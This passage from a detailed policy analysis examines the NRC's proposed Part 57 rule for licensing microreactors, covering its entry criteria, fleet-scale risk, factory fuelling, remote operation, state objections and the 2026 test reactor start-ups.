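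The NRC deliberately set no power limit, reasoning that designers of safer reactors should be free to make them more powerful. It also asked for comments on replacing the fuel limit with an "adiabatic heat rate threshold". This is a limit on how fast the core would warm up if no heat could escape. Dividing the decay heat by the core's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree, gives the rate. The table compares two illustrative cores that both contain 10 tonnes of uranium, one hour after shutdown from a year at full power:

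| | Closely packed uranium oxide fuel | Uranium oxide spread through 20 tonnes of graphite |
|---|---|---|
| Operating power | 380 megawatts | 10 megawatts |
| Decay heat | 3.8 megawatts | 0.1 megawatts |
| Heat capacity | 3.4 megajoules per degree | 33 megajoules per degree |
| Warming with no heat loss | 1.1 degrees Celsius a second | 11 degrees Celsius an hour |

Both cores meet the fuel limit, but the operators of the graphite core would have days to act, while the other core could be damaged within an hour. Meeting the fuel limit would not be enough for the 380-megawatt design to qualify, because it would also have to pass the dose test and show that it could cool itself. But a limit on heating would be a more useful backstop than a limit on mass in case the other analyses are wrong. Reviewers could still check the heating fairly easily, because it depends mainly on the reactor's power,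 its running time and the materials in its core.

### Six design attributes

The applicant must also show that the design has six attributes:

| Attribute | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Reactivity control | Operators or automatic systems can control the reactor's power and shut it down quickly, it stays shut down, and its power falls naturally as it heats up |
| Heat removal | Highly reliable passive systems keep the core cool even if the main cooling fails |
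| Fission product retention | Temperatures and pressures stay well below what the fuel and other barriers can withstand |
| Shielding | Durable shielding protects workers and the public, including during transport |
| Control of effluents | Routine radioactive releases stay within limits, and the operator can monitor them |
| Security by design | Where possible, the design itself protects the reactor, so that security does not depend only on procedures |

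A company that fuels its reactors in a factory must also build in protection against an accidental chain reaction before the reactor reaches its site.

These attributes cover dangers that the fuel limit and the dose calculation may miss, such as a core that becomes more reactive as it warms. But phrases such as "highly reliable" and "well below" leave a lot to the NRC reviewers' judgment. The applicant could support its case with analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or a combination of these. A company with a familiar fuel and a working prototype would find this much easier than one with only computer models.

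### Several reactors on one site

The NRC would apply the fuel limit to each reactor, so a company could put five reactors with 9 tonnes of fuel each on one site. Together they would hold 45 tonnes, slightly more than the molten salt reactor that the limit would exclude. Separate small cores are easier to cool than one large core, so treating them individually makes sense as long as their accidents are independent.

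An earthquake or flood could damage all five reactors at the site at once. If each released enough material to give the same person 0.5 rem, every reactor would pass the dose test on its own, but the combined dose would be 2.5 rem. The NRC's explanation of the dose criterion does not say that applicants must add up the doses from simultaneous accidents. Instead, a separate requirement would have the applicant analyse the site as a whole and set limits on how many reactors it could hold and how they could be arranged. The applicant would also have to check whether building, running or dismantling one reactor could endanger another's safety equipment, and describe any equipment the reactors share.

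Those analyses might well lead the applicant to space the reactors farther apart or have them share fewer systems. They would be more reassuring if the applicant also had to compare the 1 rem criterion with the dose from a single event that affected every reactor.

### A 1-megawatt example

Radiant, an American company, is developing a self-contained reactor called Kaleidos that produces 1 megawatt of electricity. It uses TRISO fuel, tiny grains of uranium fuel coated with carbon and silicon carbide that hold in fission products. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that Radiant has applied for a licence to receive this fuel in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and prepare it for the reactors. In November 2026 the NRC found that this work would have no significant environmental impact, but it had not granted the licence. The finding does not cover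 fuelling or running a reactor, so it does not show whether Kaleidos would meet the entry criteria.

The fuel limit should be easy to meet. If the reactor turns a third of its heat into electricity, it produces about 3 megawatts of heat. Running at that power for five years would split roughly 6 kilograms of uranium. Even if that were only 1 percent of the fuel, the core would need 0.6 tonnes. An assessor would still want the actual fuel mass, but it would have to be more than 16 times this estimate to exceed the limit.

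The dose test is much harder to judge from the reactor's size. With the dilution and breathing rate used earlier for a small TRIGA, a reactor of about 200 watts would give a dose of 1 rem if all its iodine and noble gases escaped. A 3-megawatt reactor is 15,000 times as powerful, so at the same distance its fuel and other barriers would have to hold back about 99.993 percent of those gases to keep the dose to 1 rem. This calculation leaves out any other radioactive material that might escape.

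TRISO coatings may be able to do this, since they are meant to contain fission products within each grain. To check, an assessor would also need to know the core's stock of fission products, the fraction that would escape at accident temperatures, the position of the site boundary and the resulting dose. The fraction that escapes depends on both how hot the fuel gets and the share of grains with faulty coatings. If one grain in 10,000 had failed coatings and released all its gas, the release from those grains alone would exceed the allowable one part in 15,000.

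The type of fuel is relevant to fission product retention, but it does not settle the other five attributes. The assessor would also need to know how the reactor's power responds to heat, how the core cools itself after shutdown and how thick the shielding is. Radiant's later plans may include fuelling and testing reactors before delivery, so protection during transport would matter too. The assessor could also need to analyse a whole site early on. The Vanguard USA reports that Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia, has assessed a preferred location for three Kaleidos reactors under an Army programme.

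Kaleidos therefore looks like a plausible candidate for Part 57. It almost certainly meets one numerical test, but whether it meets the more important one is undecided. The NRC can refuse an application that leaves such questions open, as it did in 2022 when it denied Oklo a licence for its Aurora microreactor because the company had not supplied enough information.

### When the applicant's model decides

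Judging a reactor by its accident dose instead of its power rewards companies for better fuel and stronger barriers. The case for this is stronger for microreactors than for research reactors, because microreactor designs vary more. The NRC expects the designs submitted under Part 57 to include both solid-fuel and liquid-fuel reactors, with at least four kinds of coolant among them.

The company seeking the lighter regime also writes the model used to determine whether its reactor qualifies. This can bias the result even if the company is honest. If a calculated dose of 1.2 rem means a longer review and 0.9 rem doesn't, engineers who get 1.2 have a reason to keep refining the calculation to bring it down. Few companies would put the same effort into checking whether a result of 0.9 was too low.

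Owners of research reactors face the same temptation, but most of their reactors use well-tested fuel and fall far below the limit. The NRC can also override an owner's calculated dose and put the reactor in the stricter class. The NRC mentions no similar power when it discusses the entry criteria for Part 57, although it could still refuse the licence.

An error in the model could also have wider effects under Part 57, because the applicant would use the same estimated release to qualify for the rule, place the site boundary and decide how rigorously to design, test and maintain safety equipment. If the estimate were ten times too low, the boundary could be too close to the reactor, and a component that mattered in the real accident might have been tested less rigorously. Separate requirements for each decision would give the NRC more chances to catch the mistake.

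The NRC replies that the dose calculation includes cautious assumptions about leaks, equipment failure, weather and the exposed person, and that applicants would have to justify whichever method they chose. It encourages them to discuss the method with staff before applying. It adds that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would review the unusual features of each design, and that the fuel limit and the six attributes would apply however low the calculated dose was.

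These safeguards depend heavily on the reviewers. The NRC expects to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application, assuming the application is complete enough that its staff need no more information. That assumption is least likely to hold for a first-of-a-kind reactor whose credible accident is disputed. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency is losing staff unusually fast. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost some of its most senior and experienced people, and that interns and fellows would replace them.

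The NRC could rely less on the applicant's model without returning to a power limit. It could require applicants to use the hypothetical accident to qualify for Part 57, and let them use the credible accident only for later decisions, such as which components need the most testing. Some safe designs would then need larger sites or have to use Part 53, at least until there was enough operating experience to support a less cautious estimate.

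## What the microreactor proposal would relax

The NRC lists 22 major features of Part 57, and most of them would save a qualifying company time, paperwork or staff. They would most help a company that wanted to sell hundreds of identical reactors. Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, argues that developers intend to deploy microreactors in fleets, while the existing rules were written for one-off projects.

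### One review for many reactors

A company could apply once for licences to run identical reactors at several sites. If it sought its construction permit and operating licences together, it would have to submit the final design and full operating programmes at the start. The NRC would carry out one safety review and might hold one hearing. In this respect Part 57 is stricter than the practice the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in 1961, which let the Atomic Energy Commission allow construction of a reactor near Detroit before it had judged the final design. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, a broadly favourable assessment from a pro-nuclear think tank, describes the finished design as an extra practical condition of entry.

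Later applicants could also rely on what the NRC calls generic finality. Once the agency had settled a question about the design or its operating programmes, the answer would stand for later reactors of the same kind. The agency could even settle the range of earthquakes and weather that the design can withstand, so a later applicant would only need to show that its site falls within that range. The safety argument is that reviewers could examine one design thoroughly and then concentrate on how the sites differ.

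In June 2026 the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia objected that the NRC would protect these designs from later challenge without the rigour it applies to similar approvals elsewhere. Their submission, *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), also objects that states and residents would get too little notice. Someone living near the 300th reactor might find that the NRC had settled the issue that worried them years earlier, in a case about a site in another state. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that finality leaves less room for case-by-case review, but finds this easier to justify for later copies than for the first reactor of a new design.

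The NRC would also let owners make more changes, such as minor improvements, without formally requesting a licence amendment. After ten years of small changes, however, reactors that started out identical might no longer match the design the NRC had reviewed.

For later copies of a microreactor, a company could begin some construction before it had a permit. It could not bring nuclear fuel or a factory-built reactor to the site, so the work would create no radiation hazard. It could also put up ordinary buildings without their counting as construction. The company would accept the risk that the NRC might refuse the permit or require changes. But money already spent on a site can make it harder to refuse a permit, as the unions feared in the Detroit case.

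The NRC describes the condition for this early start in two ways. Its Federal Register notice refers to a design the agency has already approved in a licensing proceeding, whereas its website refers to designs companies have already built and operated. The second condition would be much stricter, because the NRC can approve a reactor that has never run.

### Fuelling reactors in a factory

Owners of large power stations load fuel at the site, after the NRC has allowed them to operate. A company with a transportable reactor would rather load it in a factory, where trained workers can repeat the task with the same equipment. In June 2025, the NRC's commissioners decided that a fuelled microreactor need not count as "in operation" if it has features that prevent a chain reaction, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Advances Factory-Built Microreactor Policy*. The factory would need a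 licence to possess the fuel, and NRC staff could use its rules for non-power reactors to authorise tests there. Part 57 would build on these decisions with a manufacturing licence that covers fuelling.

The danger during transport depends greatly on how much the reactor has run. Suppose a factory tests a reactor designed to produce 3 megawatts of heat, running it for eight hours at 1 percent of full power, and ships it a month later. By the decay-heat formula used earlier, the core would then produce about a fifth of a watt. If the owner instead ran the reactor at full power for five years, the core would still produce about 5,500 watts a month after shutdown. It would also contain far more radioactive material, so the crew would need much heavier shielding.

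The attorneys general expect these shipments to expose transport workers and communities along the route to more radiation. Part 57 would let companies use risk estimates to justify the packages for fuelled reactors. The NRC has separately proposed raising the limit on radiation outside certain packages when a vehicle carries only one shipper's cargo, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

Spent fuel is a harder problem, because the United States has no permanent repository for fuel from commercial reactors. The NRC would let applicants plan to send used reactors to a central site for dismantling or refurbishment, but somebody would have to build and license that site, and a state would have to accept it. Until then, a company with 1,000 customers could leave spent fuel at 1,000 places. The attorneys general say the proposal fails to address this.

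### Standards that the applicant proposes

Part 57 would let an applicant define terms such as "safety-related", which determines what equipment must meet the strictest requirements. The applicant would have to justify its definitions with a safety analysis of the design. It could also propose its own engineering codes and use an industry-approved quality assurance programme instead of the one in Part 50. This flexibility makes sense where a rule written for water-cooled reactors requires equipment that a gas-cooled reactor does not have.

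The attorneys general object most strongly to this part of the proposal, which they say "abdicates to industry the NRC's core regulatory function". They argue that if definitions and standards differed between applications, outsiders would have few objective benchmarks for judging whether a reactor is safe enough. They want the NRC to set explicit technical requirements for every type of fuel and reactor it expects to license, and to slow down if it doesn't yet know enough to write them.

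That remedy would require the NRC to write detailed rules for designs that engineers are still changing, and the rules could become outdated before anyone built the reactors. But the complaint is strong where a definition also determines what the NRC learns later. For example, an applicant could define "basic component," and the NRC's existing rules require companies to report certain defects in basic components. If the applicant's definition left out a valve, the NRC might not hear promptly that the valve had failed, even if hundreds of other reactors contained the same one.

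### Building close to people

A construction permit could cover many sites or a large geographical area, including inside population centres. Applicants could use existing site data from federal, state or other organisations if it met NRC quality standards. They would also have an alternative to the Part 100 siting rules, which keep large power stations away from dense populations. The safety argument is based on research reactors, many of which have run on campuses for decades. The attorneys general object that many microreactor designs are untested, so residents of their states would become part of the experiment.

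The NRC had already loosened one constraint on siting in 2023, with a rule on emergency planning for small reactors and other new technologies. A large power station has an emergency planning zone about 10 miles (16 kilometres) in radius, where the authorities prepare to protect people from a passing radioactive cloud. Under the 2023 rule, an applicant with a smaller reactor may instead calculate the zone, which covers the area where the projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours and where people would need prompt protection planned in advance. The calculation accounts for the likelihood of accidents, the amount and timing of the radioactive release, and the weather. If the zone stays inside the site boundary, the owner does not need the dedicated off-site radiological plans required around a large plant.

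Suppose that an accident would give someone 400 metres from the reactor 8 rem over 96 hours, and that the dose falls in proportion to distance to the power of 1.5. The dose reaches 1 rem at:

400 × 8^(1/1.5) = 1,600 metres

The zone would therefore have a tenth of the usual radius and a hundredth of the usual area.

Part 57 would not set a predefined emergency planning zone. The owner would still need an emergency plan and have to coordinate with off-site organisations. The Breakthrough Institute considers a separate zone calculation redundant because a qualifying reactor would already have met a stricter test than the one that allows a zone to end at the site boundary.

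This is convincing if the applicant has used a maximum hypothetical accident, but less so with a maximum credible accident. An analysis that wrongly leaves out an event could let the reactor qualify and also remove the zone that might have protected people.

### Running reactors from a distance

It is difficult to keep a full control-room crew at remote mines and military bases. Part 57 would allow remote monitoring and remote or autonomous operation. If the owner could show that safety did not depend on an operator's actions, its operators could work under a general licence, with the owner responsible for their training. The owner could also propose its own rules on drug and alcohol testing and fatigue. *NRC Part 57*, a newsletter piece by genathekernel in favour of the rule, suggests that one operator could in theory run a whole fleet of reactors.

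A commercial microreactor could face lighter operator requirements than even the 5-watt reactor in Pocatello, which needs a licensed operator at the controls. Canada's unattended SLOWPOKE-2 is a precedent, but only for one well-understood design. The Breakthrough Institute, although sympathetic to the rule, warns that remote operation changes how people detect, diagnose and correct faults. It may prevent some human errors and introduce others. For example, a worker in the room might smell hot insulation before a remote operator saw an unusual reading.

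Microreactors would get targeted inspection visits instead of resident inspectors, as research reactors already do. If each of 1,000 microreactors got a week of inspection a year, and an inspector could spend 40 weeks a year on site, the NRC would need 25 inspectors just for the visits. That is possible, but Morgan Lewis reports that the Commission has approved cuts of about 38 percent in safety inspection resources and 50 percent in security inspection resources for existing large reactors. FedScoop reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would remove nearly 200 full-time NRC jobs. The Breakthrough Institute wants the NRC to explain what would replace resident inspectors and why it would be adequate.

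The NRC proposes separate security requirements for these reactors, including a cybersecurity programme focused on the digital systems whose failure would do the most harm. The reasoning is that sabotage would do less damage at a reactor that could release only a small amount of radioactive material. But theft is a separate danger, as it is at research reactors, because many microreactor designs use uranium enriched well above the level used in ordinary power stations. A fuelled reactor being shipped from the factory might therefore need strong protection even if an accident would expose people to little radiation.

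The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, may have little to say about these changes. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a new NRC rule treats off-site emergency response and physical security as outside the committee's reviews. Other reviewers would have to decide whether a microreactor's emergency plan and security were good enough.

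### Skipping the environmental review

Part 57 would let some projects use a categorical exclusion, under which an agency decides in advance that a type of action normally has no significant environmental effect. According to the newsletter, the conditions an applicant would have to meet include avoiding surface water and groundwater for cooling and using land that industry has already disturbed, such as the site of an old coal plant.

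For a small sealed reactor on an old industrial site, a full impact statement may well not reveal enough to justify its cost. But under the exclusion, a commercial microreactor of an unfamiliar design might get less environmental review than a new university reactor, which would reverse the usual order. The attorneys general call the exclusion legally impermissible because it would cover a class of commercially unproven reactors, and they want the NRC to withdraw it. The agency could answer part of this objection by limiting the exclusion to designs that have already run elsewhere.

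### Six months and billions of dollars

The NRC estimates that an operating licence would take 6 to 12 months, compared with the 18 months that President Trump's executive order allows for a decision on any new reactor. The estimate depends on a complete application, construction that finishes on time, and quick resolution of any objections at a hearing.

Under the NRC's new hearing schedules, later copies will probably meet these conditions more often than first reactors. Campbell explains that a contested application for a reactor without an approved design usually gets an 18-month schedule, while later versions of a technology already built and operated generally get 12 months. The fastest schedule is for applications that use both a categorical exclusion and earlier findings that the NRC treats as settled. Licensing a contested first reactor could therefore take more than a year even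 if the company and the NRC staff met every deadline.

The NRC estimates that the proposal would save industry and the agency a combined net $3.76 billion at a 7 percent discount rate, or $11.84 billion at 3 percent. The first figure is lower because a higher discount rate reduces the value of future savings more. According to Power Magazine, the savings come largely from fewer exemption requests and simpler reviews. The estimate rises with the number of applicants.

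The gap between the two figures gives a rough idea of when the NRC expects the savings. If they all arrived in a single year, that year would be t years away, where:

(1.07 ÷ 1.03)^t = 11.84 ÷ 3.76

If the savings all came at once, they would come about 30 years from now. In reality they would be spread over many years, but a large share must come decades from now, when the number of applicants is very uncertain. A dollar saved in 30 years is worth 41 cents today at a 3 percent discount rate and only 13 cents at 7 percent. The total at either rate is a poor guide to costs for a company deciding whether to build its first reactor in 2027.

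Both totals count only savings to industry and the NRC. The attorneys general say the agency left out the costs to states, tribes and local governments, which would have to prepare for and respond to accidents.

### The states' case and the replies

The ten attorneys general do not oppose nuclear power or new ways to license it. Their main legal argument is that Congress left the adequate protection standard unchanged when it told the NRC to work faster. They also argue that the NRC has not explained its reasoning well enough or made clear how a reactor's maker, builder and operator would share liability for an accident.

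Critics accuse the NRC of considering no alternative except leaving the rules unchanged. That accusation is too sweeping, because the agency explains why it decided against amending Parts 50 and 52 and against relying on Part 53 or the non-power rules. However, the NRC's environmental assessment lists only one alternative to the proposal.

The complaint about cumulative changes has more support. The attorneys general count seven other major regulatory changes, recent or pending, that interact with Part 57. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline shows that the NRC proposed new security requirements 11 days after the Part 57 comment period closed, then proposed rules on environmental reviews, radiation protection and reactor siting in July. Commenters therefore had to judge Part 57 before they could read proposals that would determine some of its effects. The NRC planned to publish the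 final versions of all five rules between 12 January and 26 February 2027.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, has pressed for more testing of new designs. In a 2021 report for the group, the physicist Edwin Lyman argued that reactors cooled by something other than water were not clearly safer than existing ones, and that the NRC should decide whether to require full-scale prototype tests before commercial licensing. In 2026, according to FedScoop, the group was also sceptical of the NRC's rule on reusing data from Department of Energy and military reactors. These positions concern new designs generally rather than Part 57, but they support the states' worry about approving many copies of a reactor with little operating history.

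The NRC will have to respond to the comments in its final rule. The agency maintains in the proposal that safety and security requirements would stay in proportion to the hazard. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh also defended the proposal on economic grounds, telling reporters that "regulatory uncertainty is capital risk" and that investors would go elsewhere if the risks were too high. Orrick makes a related argument for the industry, that a company cannot build a fleet if it must license every reactor as a separate project.

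The Breakthrough Institute argues that treating very different reactors alike can slow regulation without improving safety. But it says the NRC still has to justify the entry criteria and show that its oversight would work for remote and highly standardised reactors. It also asks why the NRC left some of these relaxations out of Part 53 if the same microreactor could be licensed under either rule. An answer based on the low accident dose would be consistent with graded licensing. Otherwise, two identical reactors could face different requirements just because their owners applied under different rules.

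### A fleet of 1,000 reactors

The case for lighter duties rests mainly on the harm that one reactor could do, while the business case depends on building many. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company has 1,000 identical reactors and that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a release in any year. The expected number of releases across the fleet is:

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a year

That is an average of one release every ten years. Releases would be fairly ordinary for the company and the NRC, even though a release would seem unlikely to the owner of any one reactor.

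The average is the same whether or not the reactors fail independently. The pattern of failures can be completely different, as these three invented cases show:

| | Independent failures | Hidden design flaw | Faulty software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a release | There is a 1 percent chance that the flaw exists; if it does, each reactor has a 1-in-100 yearly chance | There is a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an update that makes every reactor fail |
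| Average releases a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any release in ten years | 63 percent | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| A bad outcome | Two or three releases in a decade | About 10 releases a year until someone intervenes | 1,000 releases at once |

If failures are independent, a release in Alaska doesn't change the estimated risk of a reactor in Texas. With a shared hidden flaw, the first release would reveal that every reactor has it, and the estimated risk of each would jump from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100. The NRC might then have to shut down all 1,000. Hospitals, mines and military bases could lose power on the same day, even if their own reactors were working normally.

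A fleet also makes it easier to learn from experience. A thousand reactors provide 1,000 years of operating experience every year, and engineers can develop one repair for all of them. But a flaw may still go unnoticed for years. If the company ran only 20 reactors at first, the flaw in the table would cause a release about once every five years, so several years without a release would be little evidence of safety. Problems caused by ageing are even harder to catch early. If a seal began to fail after eight years and the company delivered 125 reactors a year, it would have delivered 1,000 reactors with that seal before the first one failed.

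Generic finality makes the power to reopen old decisions especially important. Under its existing rules for certified designs, the NRC can require a change to a settled design when the change is needed for adequate protection. For a fleet, it would need to use that power quickly, and it would need good reports of minor faults so that it could act before a radioactive release.

The 1 rem criterion limits what one person could receive in one analysed accident. It takes no account of how many reactors there are, how often they fail or how many people live nearby. Suppose that each release gave 5,000 people an average of 0.1 rem, well within the criterion. Radiation planners often assume about 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 people who each receive 1 rem, and that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. On that assumption, each release would cause an average of:

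5,000 × 0.1 × 5/10,000 = 0.25 deaths

If the estimates are right, the low dose limit would keep the fleet's toll to about one death every 40 years at 0.1 releases a year. If releases were ten times larger and ten times more frequent than predicted, the toll would be 100 times higher, or 2.5 deaths a year. Some errors would probably cancel out across many different designs, but in a fleet of identical reactors the same error would affect every one.

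The NRC could limit this danger by capping the number of reactors of a new design until the first few had run for several years and inspectors had taken some of them apart. A cap would delay the savings, and a defect that develops slowly might still go undetected, but the company would have fewer reactors to repair. The NRC's list of 22 features does not include such a cap.

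## Running a test reactor before seeking a commercial licence

Before applying for a commercial licence, a company can learn how a new reactor behaves by running a small one under a research or test licence from the NRC, or with approval from the Department of Energy or the Army. It would still need a commercial licence from the NRC to serve civilian customers, as Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains, but it could use its test results to support that application.

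The routes differ in who reviews the reactor and how much the public can see. The table draws largely on Ponangi and Lutz.

| | NRC research or test licence | Department of Energy authorisation | Army permit | NRC commercial licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research, teaching and testing | Government research and development | Military needs | Selling electricity or heat |
| Reviewer | NRC staff, and always the safeguards committee for a new test reactor | The Department's own staff | The Army, with technical help from the Department | NRC staff and the safeguards committee |
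| Public process | Published safety evaluation; mandatory hearing for a test reactor's construction permit | Internal standards and no NRC hearing | No NRC hearing, and secrecy may limit what the Army publishes | Published safety evaluation and a mandatory hearing on the construction permit |
| Permitted use | Mainly research, with limited sales | Testing, but no civilian commercial operation | Military use; sales to the public grid raise unsettled legal questions | Commercial operation |

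### Two reactors on the NRC route

In December 2023 the NRC gave Kairos Power, which is developing reactors cooled by molten salt, a permit to build Hermes, a test reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Hermes will produce 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity, and is a scaled-down version of the power reactor that Kairos wants to sell. The Department of Energy is contributing $303 million, according to Beyond Nuclear (2026), an anti-nuclear group. The NRC took a little over two years to issue the Hermes permit, and less than 18 months to issue one for a follow-on plant, Hermes 2, in 2024.

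Abilene Christian University in Texas received its permit in September 2024. Its reactor will produce 1 megawatt of heat from uranium dissolved in molten salt. Under the definition then in force, a liquid-fuelled reactor became a test reactor only above 1 megawatt, so the university's just qualified as a research reactor. The university needed only an environmental assessment, without the mandatory hearing and full environmental impact statement that Kairos needed for Hermes.

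Each owner also needs an operating licence before running its reactor. Kairos was already building Hermes in 2025. Neither reactor appears in a list from late November 2026 of reactors that had started up that year.

### From safety agreement to readiness review

The Department of Energy's route has been faster. In August 2025 the Department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program, and the companies agreed to pay their own costs. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), a repost of an article from the financial blog ZeroHedge, lists five steps.

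A company first signs a partnership agreement with the Department. The two then settle the safety criteria for the design in a nuclear safety design agreement. Deep Fission, which plans to run a reactor at the bottom of a mile-deep borehole in Kansas, had its safety design approved by August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

Next, the company submits a preliminary documented safety analysis, which sets out the hazards and the main protections while the design can still change. The final documented safety analysis covers the finished reactor and its operating limits. The last step is a readiness review, in which reviewers check that the equipment, staff and procedures match the analysis. Radiant's 1-megawatt Kaleidos was at this stage on 19 November, with fuel loading to follow.

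The Department's approval can cover much less than full operation. For MARVEL, a small reactor that Idaho National Laboratory is building for itself, the Department approved a safety analysis for a "dry" test, with no coolant in the core. For Kaleidos, it approved full-power operation. Both reactors have an approved final safety analysis, but a commercial applicant could learn far more from a full-power run than from a dry test.

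Critics dispute whether the Department has the authority to approve these reactors. In comments to the NRC, Beyond Nuclear and 12 other groups cite a 1974 law that gives the NRC authority over new demonstration reactors operated "for the purpose of demonstrating the suitability for commercial application". The Department itself describes the pilot as a way to fast-track commercial licensing. The groups add that TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos all accepted Department support for demonstration projects and still sought NRC permits.

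Ponangi and Lutz write that, under the prevailing reading of the law, the NRC has no authority over research reactors operated by the Department of Energy or its contractors. The Department has long run large test reactors in Tennessee and Idaho without NRC licences. A brief physics experiment fits this reading fairly easily, but Last Energy's pilot reactor in Texas is a harder case because it uses the full-scale core of the 20-megawatt reactor that the company wants to sell.

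### Which reactors started up in 2026

A reactor reaches criticality when its chain reaction first sustains itself. The article that Freedom Bunker reposted counts seven new designs that did so by late November:

| Reactor and developer | First criticality in 2026 | Place | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore, Los Alamos National Laboratory | April to May | Nevada | Physics experiment |
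| Mark-0, Antares | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero power |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | 18 June | Utah | Zero power |
| Unity, Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Physics test; no power figure |
| Aalo-X, Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero power |
| Groves, Oklo | 5 August | Texas | Physics test; no power figure |
| eVinci test reactor, Westinghouse | 24 August | Nevada | One-fifth scale; repeated at 663°C on 3 September |

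"Zero power" means that the chain reaction runs at such a low level that it produces almost no heat.

Other reports support five of the seven start-ups. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* gives the same date for Mark-0, and World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) covers Ward 250. Patel reported the third and fourth start-ups in *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL* (2026) and *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). World Nuclear News also reported Oklo's announcement about Groves. The evidence for the other two, the Nevada experiments outside the pilot programmes, comes from the ZeroHedge article, so five is the safer count for now.

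President Trump had set a goal of three critical reactors by 4 July, and the Department achieved four. But the order called for test reactors outside the national laboratories, and three of the four were at Idaho National Laboratory. The phrase "seven new designs" also overstates how finished the machines were. Antares has already dismantled Mark-0, according to Freedom Bunker. The company wants Mark-0's successor, Mark-1, to generate electricity at full output for six months during 2027.

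### What first criticality proves

Engineers describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reactor is critical when k equals 1. Below that point, a core with a small neutron source inside it multiplies the source's neutrons by:

M = 1 / (1 − k)

At k = 0.9 the core multiplies source neutrons by 10, and at k = 0.99 it multiplies them by 100. A crew can therefore add fuel or withdraw a control rod in small steps, count neutrons after each one and predict when the core will become critical. If the prediction from the company's computer model agrees with the measurement, the model probably describes the neutrons well. The crew has also shown that it can start a chain reaction, hold it steady and stop it.

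Power does not appear in the formula. A core can be critical at a fraction of a watt, when it needs no cooling and its fuel is barely warm. The next table applies the decay-heat formula to a reactor designed for 3 megawatts of heat, roughly the size of Kaleidos:

| Running history | Decay heat one hour after shutdown | Energy produced, compared with five years at full power |
|---|---|---|
| One day at 1 watt | 0.006 watts | Almost none |
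| 60 days at full power | 28 kilowatts | 3 percent |
| Five years at full power | 32 kilowatts | 100 percent |

The 1-watt test would reveal nothing about cooling. Running at full power for sixty days, as Radiant plans for Kaleidos, would test cooling soon after shutdown almost as well as running for five years. But the fuel would have produced only 3 percent of its intended energy, so the test could easily miss a coating that fails late in life or a pipe that corrodes slowly.

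Even a long run at full power doesn't show how a reactor would behave in an accident, unless engineers create some of the conditions for one. In 1986, engineers at EBR-II, a Department of Energy reactor in Idaho, stopped the coolant pumps at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled, and the reactor's power fell by itself. A successful test like that would give a company much stronger evidence for a claim that its reactor needs no operator action.

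Westinghouse's second experiment went somewhat further than an ordinary first start-up. Engineers can compare a hot core with a cooler one to measure how reactivity changes with temperature, which matters in any analysis of a power surge. They still need other tests to find out whether the full-size reactor can get rid of its heat.

Breakthrough Journal, which is broadly sympathetic to the pilot, makes a good case for starting with modest tests. It argues that in the past many nuclear companies went almost straight to a full-scale commercial plant and discovered problems when they were most expensive to fix. A cheap prototype can expose a bad weld or a faulty calculation years earlier.

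### The October 2026 rule on reusing data

On 22 October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule on how commercial applicants may use results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has authorised. It was due to take effect on 25 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

The NRC already gave companies with new commercial designs two ways to prove their safety features. A company can combine analysis, tests and operating experience, provided it has enough data to check its computer models for normal running, sudden changes and accidents, or it can test a prototype plant over a similar range. Either way, the evidence must extend to an "equilibrium core", in which the mix of fresh and used fuel has settled into a regular pattern, so a zero-power test with fresh fuel falls far short of the requirement.

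In April the NRC (2026) proposed adding an earlier federal authorisation as a third option alongside these two. Beyond Nuclear and its allies objected that an applicant could then replace specific tests with "consideration of relevant information" from another agency. They also complained that the NRC had not defined what it meant by a design shown to "function safely".

The NRC largely answered the first objection in the final version. It moved the new option to a separate paragraph and required applicants to show how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations, including the existing requirements for tests and analysis. Applicants must also explain how any change in the design, its functions, the hazards, the site or the safety assumptions meets the rules.

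How much test evidence a company can reuse in a commercial licence application will depend on the kind of evidence. A temperature reading from a test is as useful to the NRC as to the Department of Energy if the commercial reactor has the same fuel and layout. The company can reuse a calculation only if its assumptions still hold for the commercial reactor. The Department's conclusion that a test was safe enough is the least reusable, because it concerned one reactor at one site and the NRC has to make its own finding of adequate protection.

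Distance could make a particularly large difference. Suppose that the Department approved a test after calculating an accident dose of 0.01 rem for the nearest member of the public, 5 kilometres away, and that the company wants to sell the same reactor with a fence at 100 metres. If the dose falls in proportion to distance to the power of 1.5, the dose at the fence would be:

0.01 × (5,000 ÷ 100)^1.5 ≈ 3.5 rem

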